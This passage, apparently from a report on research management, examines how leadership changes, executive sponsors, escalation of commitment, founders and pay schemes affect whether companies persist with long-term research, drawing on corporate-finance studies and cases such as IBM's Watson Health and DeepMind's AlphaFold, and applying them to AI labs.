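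The dip also followed departures that boards supposedly did not cause. After these, 27% of companies sold or closed something in the first year, falling to 13% by the eighth. Only 96 of these 497 departures involved death or illness. Pan and colleagues counted the rest as retirements because the chief executive was over 65. A board can anticipate a retirement years ahead and choose a successor to make a particular change, so selection could still explain part of the pattern.

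Fee and colleagues found nothing unusual after departures of this kind, which is a little puzzling. One of the two tests measures whether companies move further than usual in either direction, and the other measures whether most new leaders share a modest tendency. A shared dip could be too small to show up in the first test. That probably explains some of the disagreement, though perhaps not all.

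### When the predecessor stays

If new leaders end programmes that their predecessors protected, they should end fewer while the predecessor is still on the board. Pan and colleagues found this pattern in the business units that companies dropped. In a new chief executive's first three years, a unit in the least profitable tenth was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be dropped than other units if the old chief executive had left the board, and about 9 points more likely if the old chief executive had stayed as chairman. Companies also dropped fewer weak units when more of the old management team sat on the board.

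Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 successions at high-technology companies, which resemble AI labs more than the average American company does. The old chief executive stayed as chair for at least a year in 39% of cases and for at least three years in 26%. Companies where the old chief executive stayed changed their strategies less. According to Lehigh University's summary of the research, they made fewer acquisitions and sold fewer businesses. Quigley and Hambrick also report support for their prediction that change picks up once the old chief executive leaves the board. They found that having the old chief executive stay did more to prevent big improvements in performance than to prevent big declines.

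The selection effect also arises here, because a board that likes the current strategy has more reason than one that wants change to keep the chief executive who designed it as a director. To account for this, Quigley and Hambrick controlled for the company's earlier performance and for signs that the board wanted change. They also cite an older study in which the best-performing chief executives were only 10 percent more likely to stay on the board than the worst. Pan and colleagues looked at companies with staggered boards, where only about a third of the directors come up for election each year, so a new chief executive needs at least two elections to replace most of them. New chief executives at these companies were slower to drop their predecessors' weak units. This evidence is cleaner because companies usually adopted staggered boards long before the succession in question.

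A former chief executive who remains as chair may therefore give a research programme more time. The studies don't show whether the programmes that get more time are worth continuing.

### Insiders and outsiders

People often assume that a board hires an outsider when it wants a shake-up. The evidence on selling weak businesses supports this, since Pan and colleagues found that outsiders dropped their predecessors' worst units more readily than insiders did. The evidence on research points the other way.

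Kluppel, Anand and Gbedjemaiho, in *Do Outside CEOs Change Firm Strategy More (or Less) Than Inside CEOs?*, compared 944 chief executives, 287 of them outsiders, at 580 American companies between 1992 and 2017. They sorted each company's patent applications for each year into 638 fields of technology and measured how much the mix shifted from one year to the next. A company that doubled its patents in the same fields counted as not having changed direction, which sensibly distinguishes a new direction from a bigger budget. Outsiders changed direction less than insiders in their first few years, although the researchers had expected them to change it more. After that, they behaved like insiders.

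Kluppel and colleagues suggest that outsiders don't yet know the company's research well enough to steer it. This would also explain why they are quicker to sell businesses. Anyone can see from the accounts that a division is losing money, but deciding which of two approaches to chip design to abandon takes knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Patents also lag behind research decisions. An application filed in a leader's first year usually comes from work the previous leader paid for, so some of the apparent steadiness may be the result of the predecessor's decisions.

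In early 2021, Intel's board seems to have hired a chief executive to support research rather than cut it. It replaced Robert Swan, who had joined the company in 2016, with Patrick Gelsinger, an engineer with 30 years' experience there. Swan had sold off a wireless-chip unit and a memory-chip business, and Intel had lost its lead in making fast chips. The board had picked Gelsinger to do something like what he did next, which someone looking only at his actions would miss.

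The findings for patents are different again. Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, estimated that a change of chief executive raised a company's number of patents over the following five years by 106%, and the number of citations to them by 273%. Chief executives promoted from within did better than those hired from outside, and whether the previous one was forced out generally made no significant difference.

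Bereskin and Hsu's estimate of a doubling is probably wrong. They tried to deal with selection by using the old chief executive's age to predict departures, since people near 65 tend to retire whatever is happening in the lab. But age may also affect research directly. They cite earlier work suggesting that chief executives cut investment just before they leave, to make the last years' profits look better. If so, a new leader could get credit for a recovery that was mostly the end of the old one's cuts. The direction of the result may well be right, though, and it is a useful corrective to the idea that new leaders are bad for research.

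### Why a reversal may need a new person

In the example of 200 companies, unhappy boards got their way 80% of the time whoever was in charge. That rate is too high for existing chief executives, many of whom would resist cancelling something they had started. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) found that drug companies were more likely to continue delayed trials when the chief executive had personally begun the project.

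*Managerial Turnover and Strategic Change*, a paper in the journal Management Science, gives a theory of this reluctance. In the theory, managers care about both the company's long-term success and their own reputations. Reversing an earlier decision would mean admitting it was a bad one, so they hold on even when internal figures favor stopping. The owners may then do best to dismiss the manager to get the strategy changed. Oddly, they sometimes dismiss a more able manager when they would have kept a less able one, so a dismissal is poor evidence that the person was bad at the job.

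In the model in *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2007), a company always replaces its manager when it changes strategy, even though a newcomer is no better at the work. It does so because the old manager has a private reason to let the new strategy fail, or at least not to work very hard on it. Suppose a lab head bet on one method for building AI models and the company now wants her to switch to another. People will think her original choice was poor if the new method works, but may decide she was right if it fails.

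But changing the manager costs money. The old manager works partly to prove that her first choice was right. A newcomer has no such motive, so the company must pay him more to get the same effort. In the model, companies therefore put off changing strategy even after everyone knows that a better one exists. Casamatta and Guembel cite DaimlerChrysler as an example. Jürgen Schrempp built the carmaker through a 1998 merger and kept his job through years of poor results. When Dieter Zetsche replaced him in January 2006, the company dropped Schrempp's global strategy almost at once. Casamatta and Guembel accept that the board probably chose Zetsche partly for his reputation for cutting costs at Chrysler.

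The theory changes what the invented example means. Suppose that existing chief executives resist, so that an unhappy board gets its cancellation only 10% of the time unless it changes the leader. Companies with a new chief executive still cancel 68% of the time, as before, but companies that keep theirs now cancel only 10% of the time. If leaders left at random, companies with new ones would cancel 45% of the time and the rest 10%. In this version, the board wants the cancellation and the new leader makes it possible, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused it, because a cancellation usually needs both.

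Investment dips after leaders retire or die, which is some evidence for this version. But this version depends on a board that can replace the leader, and a founder who controls the company's votes may not face such a board.

### IBM's Watson Health

Watson Health was an IBM business that sold data, software and AI tools to hospitals, insurers and drug companies. In 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called world-class healthcare for everyone the company's "moon shot", as Global Relay's *Private equity investment gives Watson Health data a new lease of life* recounts. IBM spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build the business. Rometty stepped down in 2020 and Arvind Krishna replaced her. By February 2021, newspapers were reporting that IBM wanted to sell Watson Health, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of the business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly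 for more than $1 billion.

The order of events looks like a new leader ending the old leader's favourite project, and some of the facts support that. AIwire's *IBM Reportedly Looking to Sell its Unprofitable Watson Health Business* (2021) connects the possible sale to Krishna's plan to streamline the company and compete in cloud computing. Watson Health had about $1 billion a year in revenue and no profit, so it closely resembles the weak inherited units that Pan and colleagues found new chief executives dropping.

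But the business was struggling before Krishna took over. MD Anderson, a leading cancer centre, ended its relationship with IBM while Rometty was still in charge. ISG's *IBM Watson Health* reports that the news reached the audience's phones while she was speaking at a healthcare conference, and that an ISG partner who was there later called it the beginning of the end. IBM had also turned towards the cloud before Krishna took charge, buying Red Hat, whose software helps businesses use cloud services, for $34 billion in 2019. Having just approved a purchase of that size, the board probably wanted a chief executive who would build on it.

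So the board may have chosen Krishna for a strategy with little room for healthcare, though that strategy didn't single out Watson Health. In October 2020 Krishna announced that IBM would split off its IT services unit, which brought in almost $20 billion a year. He told Fortune (2020) that IBM could still enter new areas "as long as they're aligned with hybrid cloud and A.I." IBM had always marketed Watson Health as an AI business, so it could have kept the unit under that rule, and someone had to judge that it didn't fit.

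Krishna has given more than one reason for the sale. In a 2021 interview he said that healthcare was more subtle and regulated than other fields and that "maybe we were too optimistic". A Francisco Partners press release (2022) quotes an IBM executive describing the sale as a step towards focusing on cloud and AI. Krishna later told a conference that IBM lacked expertise in healthcare, WRAL TechWire reports. All of these reasons could be true. It was easier for Krishna to call the plan too optimistic than it would have been for Rometty, who had made the promises.

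Around the same time, Oracle was spending $28 billion on the health-records company Cerner, and Microsoft nearly $20 billion on Nuance, whose software many hospitals use. Both companies evidently thought healthcare was worth investing in, but they were buying established products, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether a different chief executive would have kept IBM's unprofitable one.

IBM's sale to Francisco Partners was also not a cancellation. Francisco Partners got data sets and software, including imaging products, and kept the existing management team to run them as a separate company. IBM kept the Watson name. For the people working on those products, the change of chief executive may have led to little more than a change of owner.

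The case shows that the trouble began before Krishna took over and that the sale was part of a wider reorganisation. It can't show what Rometty would have done if she had stayed another two years, or whether another successor would have sold. Better evidence would be a record of what IBM's directors asked the candidates about Watson Health, or signs that the company had approached buyers before Krishna took over. SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022) dates the first press reports of a possible sale to February 2021, by which time executives had considered taking the unit public through a merger with a blank-check company. Such discussions take time to prepare, but the reports don't give a start date.

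## When does an executive sponsor protect good research or prolong bad research?

Ginni Rometty supported Watson Health for years as IBM's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis supported AlphaFold as DeepMind's. IBM eventually sold much of Watson Health for far less than it had spent building it. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold's second version. While the work was under way, though, both sponsors could have defended it in much the same way, by pointing to an important goal and some promising early results. A powerful sponsor's support is therefore poor evidence of whether a programme is good. How the sponsor responds to disappointing results is more useful evidence.

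### What sponsors do

A sponsor wins resources, shields the team from short-term targets and helps decide what an ambiguous result means. The electrolyte programme's sponsor paid for its laboratory and lent it processors. After the programme missed its target at the second review, somebody also had to persuade the lab head that the lost computing time might explain the miss. A lab head will probably trust that explanation more from a senior colleague than from the programme lead, who has a job to protect. But a sponsor who likes the programme may find a similar explanation for every missed target.

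Much of the research on this subject concerns champions, people who promote an idea inside an organisation whether or not they are senior enough to fund it. Donald Schön's *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (Harvard Business Review, 1963) argued that a radical idea either finds a champion or dies. Organisations resist such ideas, so somebody has to treat the idea as their own and risk their reputation for it. Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins, in *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), compared 25 champions with 25 similar colleagues who had not championed anything. The champions took more risks and tried to influence people more often, using a wider variety of tactics.

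Neither work shows that champions choose better ideas, and someone who skillfully promoted a hopeless project would also fit the description. Champions who have staked their reputations on an idea have a strong reason to keep defending it after the evidence turns against it, so the commitment that gets a radical idea started may also make it hard to stop.

A sponsor's protection can be valuable when it keeps a test reliable enough to be worth running. In the earlier example of a research idea with a 10% chance of being feasible, a test costing $30 million was worth $69 million on average, because 90% of feasible ideas passed it and only 20% of infeasible ones did. Suppose the flagship model takes most of the team's processors, and a feasible idea then passes only 45% of the time. A pass would raise the chance of feasibility to only 20%, and the test would lose $7.5 million on average. A sponsor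 who gets the processors back restores the test's average value to $69 million.

Suppose the sponsor doesn't get the processors back, and the idea fails the underpowered test. Its chance of being feasible falls only from 10% to about 7%. Running the test again with enough processors is worth about $23 million, so the sponsor is right to ask for another try. If the idea fails the full test, its chance of being feasible is 1.4%, and asking for another try is a mistake. The sponsor might make the same plea in both cases, so the lab head has to know what resources the team had. This is another reason to ask for the plot of error against compute.

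### AlphaFold between two contests

A protein's function depends on its shape, and scientists had spent half a century looking for a fast and accurate way to find it, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to the measured shape.

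DeepMind first entered the CASP protein-structure prediction competition in 2018 and won. On the hardest proteins, its median score was 58.9, and the next best team's was 52.5. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that AlphaFold was far more accurate than other computational methods but still less accurate than laboratory methods.

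Soon afterwards, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the margin was unusual but the problem was not solved. He thought scores might reach about 85 in another four years if the trend continued, but he saw no real reason to expect that without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also pointed out that biologists were not producing new protein structures any faster, so DeepMind could not count on a surge of new data.

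DeepMind's leaders kept the programme after it took first place, but they changed its method. DeepMind (2020) credits the improvement to new deep-learning architectures, which were built by a team that Jumper led. An executive could sensibly have stopped after the win, since DeepMind went on to publish a paper in *Nature* with the code, and other groups were free to take the method further. Many did, and by the 2020 contest more than half of the entries used some form of deep learning.

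In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins, 25 points ahead of the next best. The announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gave its average error as about 1.6 angstroms, roughly the width of an atom. The biologist David Baker, whose system used some of DeepMind's ideas from 2018, told MIT Technology Review that it had come a "very distant second". AlQuraishi had predicted that this advance would take four years, but it took two.

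This patience depended on money from elsewhere. DeepMind's UK accounts record losses of about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, and in 2019 its parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. AlphaFold must have been a small part of the lab's spending, since the 2020 system trained on only 128 specialised processors. It therefore had sponsors at two levels. Alphabet's executives accepted the whole lab's losses, and Hassabis protected a fairly cheap programme within it. A sponsor whose programme needs tens of thousands of processors for one convincing test has a much harder job.

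The 2018 result was strong evidence that the team was better than its rivals, the next stage was cheap, and the possible benefit was enormous. Fortune wrote in 2020 that predicting protein shapes might cut years and hundreds of millions of dollars from the development of a drug. Counting that whole benefit, another two years of work would have been reasonable even if it was likely to fail. But most of the benefit would go to people other than Google. Hassabis made AlphaFold widely available for free, which reportedly caused friction inside Google, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. The case for continuing was much weaker if judged only by what Google could earn from it.

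The AlphaFold team's later history is a reason not to give the sponsor all the credit. DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors in the year before July 2026, while Hassabis was still running the lab, so the loss of a sponsor can't explain it. The scientists also still had questions to work on. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* points out that AlphaFold cannot simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells. Either Hassabis no longer thought this work was the best use of those people, or he could not protect it from the demands of Gemini.

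People also tell this story because it ended well. A laboratory that won a contest, then worked for years without improving on its first result, would not get a Nobel Prize or much press coverage, so nobody knows how many such laboratories there have been.

### Staw's experiment

The classic evidence that sponsors hold on too long comes from an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students played a senior executive at a struggling company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. They read ten years of sales and profit figures and chose one division to receive an extra $10 million for research and development. Half of them then learned that over the next five years their division had recovered while the other declined, and the other half learned the reverse. Finally, they all divided another $20 million between the two divisions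 as they liked.

Students whose choice had gone badly gave the division they had picked 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, while those whose choice had gone well gave theirs 46.0%, about $9 million. The pattern was weaker among students who read that somebody else had made the first decision. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a bad decision put more money into it to prove that they were right.

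Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, pointed out a problem with this interpretation. The students didn't have enough information to work out which division would earn more from an extra dollar, so they could defend either choice. They might reasonably have thought, for example, that a division in trouble needed the money more. Armstrong and colleagues also reran the experiment with advertising and product design in place of research, and found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people. In the first comparison, the group with bad news reinvested 57.8% and the group with good news 58.8%. They also describe an earlier repeat of Staw's key condition, in which 96 people reinvested only 46%.

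Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's original text into Polish and gave it to another 365 people. The participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. However, the researchers did not ask them to explain their first choice in writing, as Staw had asked his students to do, and this might matter. If people escalate in order to justify themselves, writing down a justification could be an important part of the cause. An executive who has presented a programme to the board has done the equivalent.

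Other replications have had mixed results. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists that failure and one mixed result. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's findings. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but much less reliable than its fame suggests.

One of those conditions could be unclear evidence. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people decide repeatedly how much to spend on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some got clear feedback and others got ambiguous feedback. In the second phase, everyone got bad news, and only the people who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. Long-term research produces ambiguous feedback for years, so its sponsors are in the same position as the people who spent more.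 Some of what looks like wounded pride could therefore be ordinary uncertainty, since someone who has seen only ambiguous results has less reason to trust the latest bad one.

### Delayed drug trials

Students playing executives have no career or budget at stake. Guenzel and Liu studied real decisions about 11,228 drug projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. Each project had just completed an early or middle-stage clinical trial, and the company had to decide whether to pay for the next stage. They found that chief executives are more committed to projects they began themselves.

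Guenzel and Liu found that companies were less likely to stop a drug project when its trial ran late. They measured delay by comparing the completion date a company gave when it registered the trial with the actual date, and the average delay was nearly a year. Companies stopped 31% of projects on average, and a delay one standard deviation longer made stopping 4.4 percentage points less likely, which means about 266 cancellations per 1,000 projects instead of 310. Delay ought, if anything, to make a company slightly more willing to stop, because the delay is a sunk cost and leaves the drug with less time under patent.

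Most decisions would have been the same with or without a delay. The median delay was three months, which made a company only 0.6 percentage points more likely to continue. The full 4.4-point increase would require a delay of nearly two years.

The difficulty is that a company might extend a trial because the early results were exciting, and then continue developing the drug for the same reason. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked for delays that had nothing to do with the drug. A hospital running many trials at once has trouble finding patients and staff, which slows all of them. So they measured how much more crowded each of a trial's locations became between the trial's start and end, and used the largest increase, because a trial can't finish until the last results come in. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding added almost four months to a trial. These delays made companies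 about as reluctant to stop as delays in general did.

Crowding could still be related to quality if the busiest hospitals are also the best, or if a whole field of medicine becomes promising at once and fills hospitals with its trials. Guenzel and Liu checked 26 measures of hospital quality and found no meaningful relationship with crowding. They also recalculated crowding using only trials for unrelated diseases, and the result hardly changed. Delay was unrelated to an outside firm's estimates of each drug's chance of approval, to expected sales, and to how many doses the company had tried.

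Unexpected costs showed a similar pattern. When a foreign currency rose against the dollar, trials in that country cost more than planned, and companies became about 1.75 percentage points less likely to stop those projects for each standard deviation of extra cost. Drug quality probably doesn't explain this, since exchange rates are unlikely to affect it.

The effect of delay was about twice as strong where the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the trial phase. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.057). Companies that replaced their chief executive during a trial may already have been looking for things to cut. Still, the finding agrees with the laboratory studies summarised in *Vicarious Entrapment*, in which people escalated their commitment less when they had not made the first decision. In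 *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone else.

Delay also had a much stronger effect when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price. Guenzel and Liu's theory is that weak managers take longer to finish a trial, but investors can't directly observe who is weak. If a chief executive cancels a delayed project, investors may conclude that she ran it badly, so she keeps it going. If investors knew her ability, the delay wouldn't affect her choice. This fits *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (Mattei, 2026), which found that people persist with failing plans partly to protect their reputation, and do so less when nobody is watching. But if reputation were the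 whole explanation, younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead of them, should have reacted more strongly to delay than older ones. Guenzel and Liu found no significant difference, so some of the effect may come from a private reluctance to accept a loss.

This persistence displaced other projects. After a year's delay, a company started about one fewer new drug project over the following year, compared with a median of four. The projects it didn't start were mostly for other diseases. Similarly, an over-protected programme in an AI laboratory is likely to do the most harm to proposals that never get any processors, and the people who made those proposals may never learn why they were turned down.

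"Excess" commitment was not always bad for patients. Among drugs for rare diseases, which often have few or no treatments, a six-month delay caused by crowding raised the chance that the drug reached the market by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. More disciplined companies would presumably have dropped some of these drugs. Drugs that reached the market because of delay had slightly more reports of harmful side effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with AlphaFold, the company's persistence mostly benefited people other than its shareholders.

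Guenzel and Liu's study is less informative about what companies do with failing research than its title suggests. They included only trials that had met their goals, so that a bad result would not explain a cancellation. The bad news they studied was lateness, which is milder than a failed test. Nobody could repeat the study on AI laboratories, because the laboratories don't register expected completion dates for their programmes.

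### Pay and pet projects

Even a manager with no pride at stake may keep a bad project going too long because of how the company pays her. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, argue that a company can't easily reward both success and stopping. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 10 for a successful product and nothing otherwise. She will continue with a product that almost nobody wants, because a small chance of 10 is better than nothing. If the company offers her 4 for stopping, she may stop, but success is now worth only 6 more to her than giving up. To restore the gap of 10, the company has to raise the bonus for success to 14. It must therefore either pay more for success or accept some bad products.

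On this account, the company knowingly continues some bad products because preventing this would cost more than allowing it. That might be rational, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a manager's failure to let go of a bad product.

Other pay schemes make things worse. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) studied drug companies that began paying managers for moving projects forward. The managers then sent more of their companies' own drugs into clinical trials, including less promising ones. An AI laboratory's equivalent would be a bonus for launching training runs, whatever anyone learned from them. Some drug companies have tried rewarding teams for stopping instead.

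Chief executives seem to acquire more pet projects the longer they stay. A pet project is one that a company keeps because a powerful person favours it, whatever the evidence. Pan and colleagues found that investment dips under new chief executives and later rises. *The Vicious Cycle of CEO Pet Projects*, in strategy+business, reports that the average company's annual investment rate rose by 40% between a chief executive's first and eighth years, and that the number of acquisitions doubled. Investors reacted less and less favourably to the announcements, and negatively by the later years. Pan and colleagues connect this to the chief executive's growing control over the board. Acquisitions differ from research programmes in many ways, but both need somebody who can say no to the chief executive.

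A fall in the share price on the day a deal is announced shows only that investors disliked the deal. They also dislike some good long-term investments, so the figures aren't enough to show that all those late acquisitions were pet projects.

### Telling conviction from a pet project

Sponsors of both good and bad programmes usually believe in the work, so asking them whether they do is little use. A board or lab head can learn more by asking three other questions, even before anyone knows the outcome.

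A sponsor is less likely to prolong bad research if they say in advance what result would change their mind. People keep backing failing projects partly by reinterpreting bad results, which is harder if they wrote down a condition beforehand. The condition has to cover resources as well as results. The electrolyte team missed its 10 percent target by one point, but it was using an outdated model and lacked the 4,000 processors that a proper test needed, so a rule that ended the programme for that miss would have been unreasonable. A fair condition would have been 10 percent on a current model with 4,000 processors, which would also have forced the lab head to decide whether to supply the processors.

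A sponsor is more likely to prolong bad research when critics can't reach the person who decides. Researchers at Google choose which leaders to align themselves with partly by who can get them computing power, which gives them good reason to keep their doubts to themselves. If the sponsor is also the only person who reports on the programme to the chief executive, the chief executive may never hear bad news. Critics can be wrong, or want the computing power for their own work. Jakub Pachocki, for example, criticised Jerry Tworek's plans at OpenAI while backing the rival approach. Giving critics access is still useful because their objections then have to be answered on technical grounds, as Pachocki's did.

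One test of a sponsor's support is whether they would fund the programme today if someone else had proposed it. In Guenzel and Liu's comparison, delay had only about half as much effect on companies that had changed their chief executive, which gives a rough idea of how much the sponsor's own involvement matters. Sponsors find the test hard to answer honestly because past spending also changes what people believe about a project's chances. A lab head could get a better answer by giving the proposal and results, without the history, to a colleague from another division and asking how the proposal would rank. Some sponsors do end programmes they championed, as General Motors' chief executive did with the company's robotaxi business.

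In 2018, AlphaFold would have done well on two of these questions and looked doubtful on the third. DeepMind does not seem to have published a stopping rule, but the contest supplied a date, a score and judges who didn't work for Hassabis. If the new design had scored 60 in 2020, everyone in the field would have known within days. Critics were also easy to find, and AlQuraishi's doubts were public. But Hassabis has said that a friend at Cambridge got him interested in protein folding when he was a student in the 1990s, so an unfriendly colleague could easily have called AlphaFold his pet project, although academic groups had been working on the problem for decades without his encouragement.

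Circassia, a British drug company, did well on the same questions, but its programme still failed. Its allergy treatments had good early data, but a large trial failed in June 2016, and its chief executive, Steve Harris, had to tell the stock market. Because a clinical trial sets its measure of success before it starts, Harris couldn't easily reinterpret the result, and his investors saw it at the same time he did. Citeline's *The Value Of Being Decisive On Strategic Needs* describes how he quickly moved the company into treatments for lung diseases and made a deal with AstraZeneca. The profile is flattering, and Harris had little choice by then. Still, he had been committed to the allergy work and gave it up when the evidence came in, so its failure doesn't suggest it was a pet project. The three questions can show whether a sponsor is paying attention to evidence, but not whether the science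 will work.

Watson Health does much worse. Rometty's "moon shot" of world-class healthcare for everyone had no deadline or measure of success, so no single result could show that IBM had missed it. The most visible critics were customers, and one of them, MD Anderson, had publicly left before IBM changed course. Krishna's decision to sell is weak evidence on the third question, because the board may have picked him for a different strategy. All of this evidence comes from speeches and press reports. IBM's internal reviews may have had firm targets that Rometty never mentioned in public, in which case her directors could have answered the first question much better than an outsider can.

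## Do a leader's background, pay and investors affect patience with research?

A board choosing a chief executive can see whether she founded a company or holds patents, but not how she will react when her own programme there misses a target. It also decides how to pay her and how readily to dismiss her. Economists have studied founders, patent holders, pay and dismissal, mostly at large American companies and mostly by counting patents.

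### Founders

Founders have a reputation for backing projects that a hired manager would cancel. Comparing them with hired managers can't show whether they deserve it, because founders tend to run younger companies, which may be more inventive anyway. To address this problem, Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, studied listed American companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a hired manager replaced a founder, the company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 43.8%.

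R&D spending doesn't explain the fall. Lee and colleagues accounted for it, and they found no evidence that founders spent more on R&D than professional managers. Founder-led companies produced more of both the best and the worst patents, and more that explored new areas. When a professional took over, inventors left, so the successor may have had a similar budget but fewer of the people who knew how to use it. This could also be why Fee and colleagues saw nothing unusual in companies' investment after a chief executive died, since they didn't measure what the money produced.

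The sample must be small, though, because *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) lists only 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, and only some of those executives can have been founders. After a sudden death, employees also lose someone they may have joined the company to work with, and the board has to find a replacement in a hurry. More inventors might stay through a planned handover, so 43.8% probably overestimates what a company loses when its founder retires.

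### Inventors, and people who started work in a recession

Bostan and Mian (2019), in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation*, found that companies had more patents and citations when the chief executive was an inventor. This held when they compared the same company under different leaders and when they looked only at founders, so the result isn't just an effect of founders running companies. They also found that companies led by inventors tolerated failure better, which is a closer measure of patience than patent counts. But a board that has decided to take research more seriously might well choose an inventor as chief executive, in which case some of the change would have happened anyway.

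Some influences on a leader are mostly luck. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who started their careers in a recession spent less on R&D, equipment and overheads, and earned a similar return on assets. Because people can choose when to enter the job market, the researchers looked for a recession in the year each person turned 24 instead of the year they started work. This doesn't rule out boards choosing frugal executives on purpose.

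Investors seem to like chief executives who started their careers in a recession. Schoar and Zuo (2016), in *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?*, looked at 2,249 changes of chief executive, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s. Over the three days around the announcement, the company's shares beat its industry by 0.87% on average if the new chief executive was a recession starter, and lagged by 0.05% otherwise. The rise was larger at companies whose shares had done badly over the previous year. Investors may therefore have welcomed thrift because there was waste to cut, and the figures don't show that they wanted less research in particular.

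### Overconfident chief executives

Long-shot research might need a leader who overrates its chances. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) counted chief executives as overconfident if they held on to stock options that had gained a lot of value and could be cashed in. Most of a chief executive's wealth already depends on the company, so a cautious one will usually cash in such options. The study covered 627 chief executives at 290 large companies, mostly in manufacturing and technology, between 1980 and 1994. Citation-weighted patents were 25 to 35% higher when an overconfident chief executive arrived.

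Their explanation is that a chief executive takes a company in a new direction partly to prove her ability. If the attempt fails, people conclude that she lacks talent, and she may lose her job. An overconfident chief executive underestimates that risk. The difference was larger in more competitive industries, where success is stronger evidence of talent. It was also larger when the chief executive was chairman and president as well, or when the company had more cash, so overconfidence mattered more where fewer people could overrule her. Higher R&D spending accounts for part of the difference. Galasso and Simcoe's 2010 paper puts the increase in spending at a similar size to the increase in patents, while University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* puts it at about 15%.

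Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found much the same for 1993 to 2003, measuring overconfidence by options and by whether newspapers called a chief executive confident or cautious. The benefit appeared only in innovative industries. In one set of estimates in their *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"*, companies in those industries with overconfident chief executives had roughly 17% more patents on the options measure and 36% more on the newspaper measure, while the difference in other industries was about zero. Their main definition of an innovative industry is based on citations per patent and is a little odd, since it includes office furniture in all eleven years and chemicals and pharmaceuticals in only two. The results also held, though, under a second definition based on citations per company.

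Some of these chief executives may not have been overconfident. A chief executive who knows that good inventions are coming has good reason to keep her stock options. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend in patents before the new leader arrived, which makes it less likely that she inherited a lab that was already improving. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the board wanted a bolder strategy and chose a leader who would pursue it.

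These findings are less reassuring for a programme that already exists. Galasso and Simcoe argue that overconfident leaders stand out for starting major changes of direction, rather than for unreasonable persistence. Such a leader might launch an ambitious ten-year effort and pay for it by cancelling the previous chief executive's. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) also lists the failures that other researchers connect with such leaders, including acquisitions that destroy value, pioneering products that flop and inaccurate forecasts.

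### What patents miss

Almost all of this evidence comes from patent counts, which are a poor measure of long-term AI research. A programme four years into an eight-year problem may have nothing to patent, so its patent record can look the same for years whether a leader protects it or closes it. If the work succeeds, the lab may keep it secret or publish it, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold's 2018 method, and it would then show up weakly in patent data, if at all. Patent citations also take years to accumulate, and they come from inventors working on similar things, so a result in a very new field will collect few at first.

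Patent counts measure whether a company keeps producing new things, but not whether anyone was willing to wait for them. The findings about founders and inventors give reason to expect more exploration under such leaders, but they don't establish that a founder would have given the electrolyte team its 4,000 processors.

### How to pay someone to explore

A board can change a leader's pay but not her background. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how a company should pay someone to try something new when it can see only her results.

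Manso's model has two periods, and the manager's work succeeds or fails in each. She can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new method with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds, and going back to the conventional one if it fails.

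Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be useless or to succeed 80% of the time, so its chance on the first try is 40%. Sticking with the conventional method gives 1.00 success on average over the two periods. Exploring gives 0.40 in the first period. In the second, it gives 0.32 from the cases where the new method worked and 0.30 from the cases where the manager went back to the conventional one. The total is 1.02, so the company should want her to explore.

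Whether she does so depends on the pay scheme. The table gives what she can expect, counted in bonuses.

| Pay scheme | Conventional method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| One bonus per success, secure job | 1.00 | 1.02 |
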